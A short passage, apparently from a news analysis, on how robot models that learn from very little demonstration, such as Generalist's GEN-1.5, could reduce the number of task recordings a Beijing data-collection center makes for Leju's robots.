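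The number of demonstrations needed per task could still fall sharply. Generalist says its newer model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. A thousand recordings of the Beijing center's average length take ten hours. If Leju's robots become able to learn from as little data, the center will have little reason to record the same task a thousand times, but it will still need a wide range of tasks for pretraining and places to test the results.
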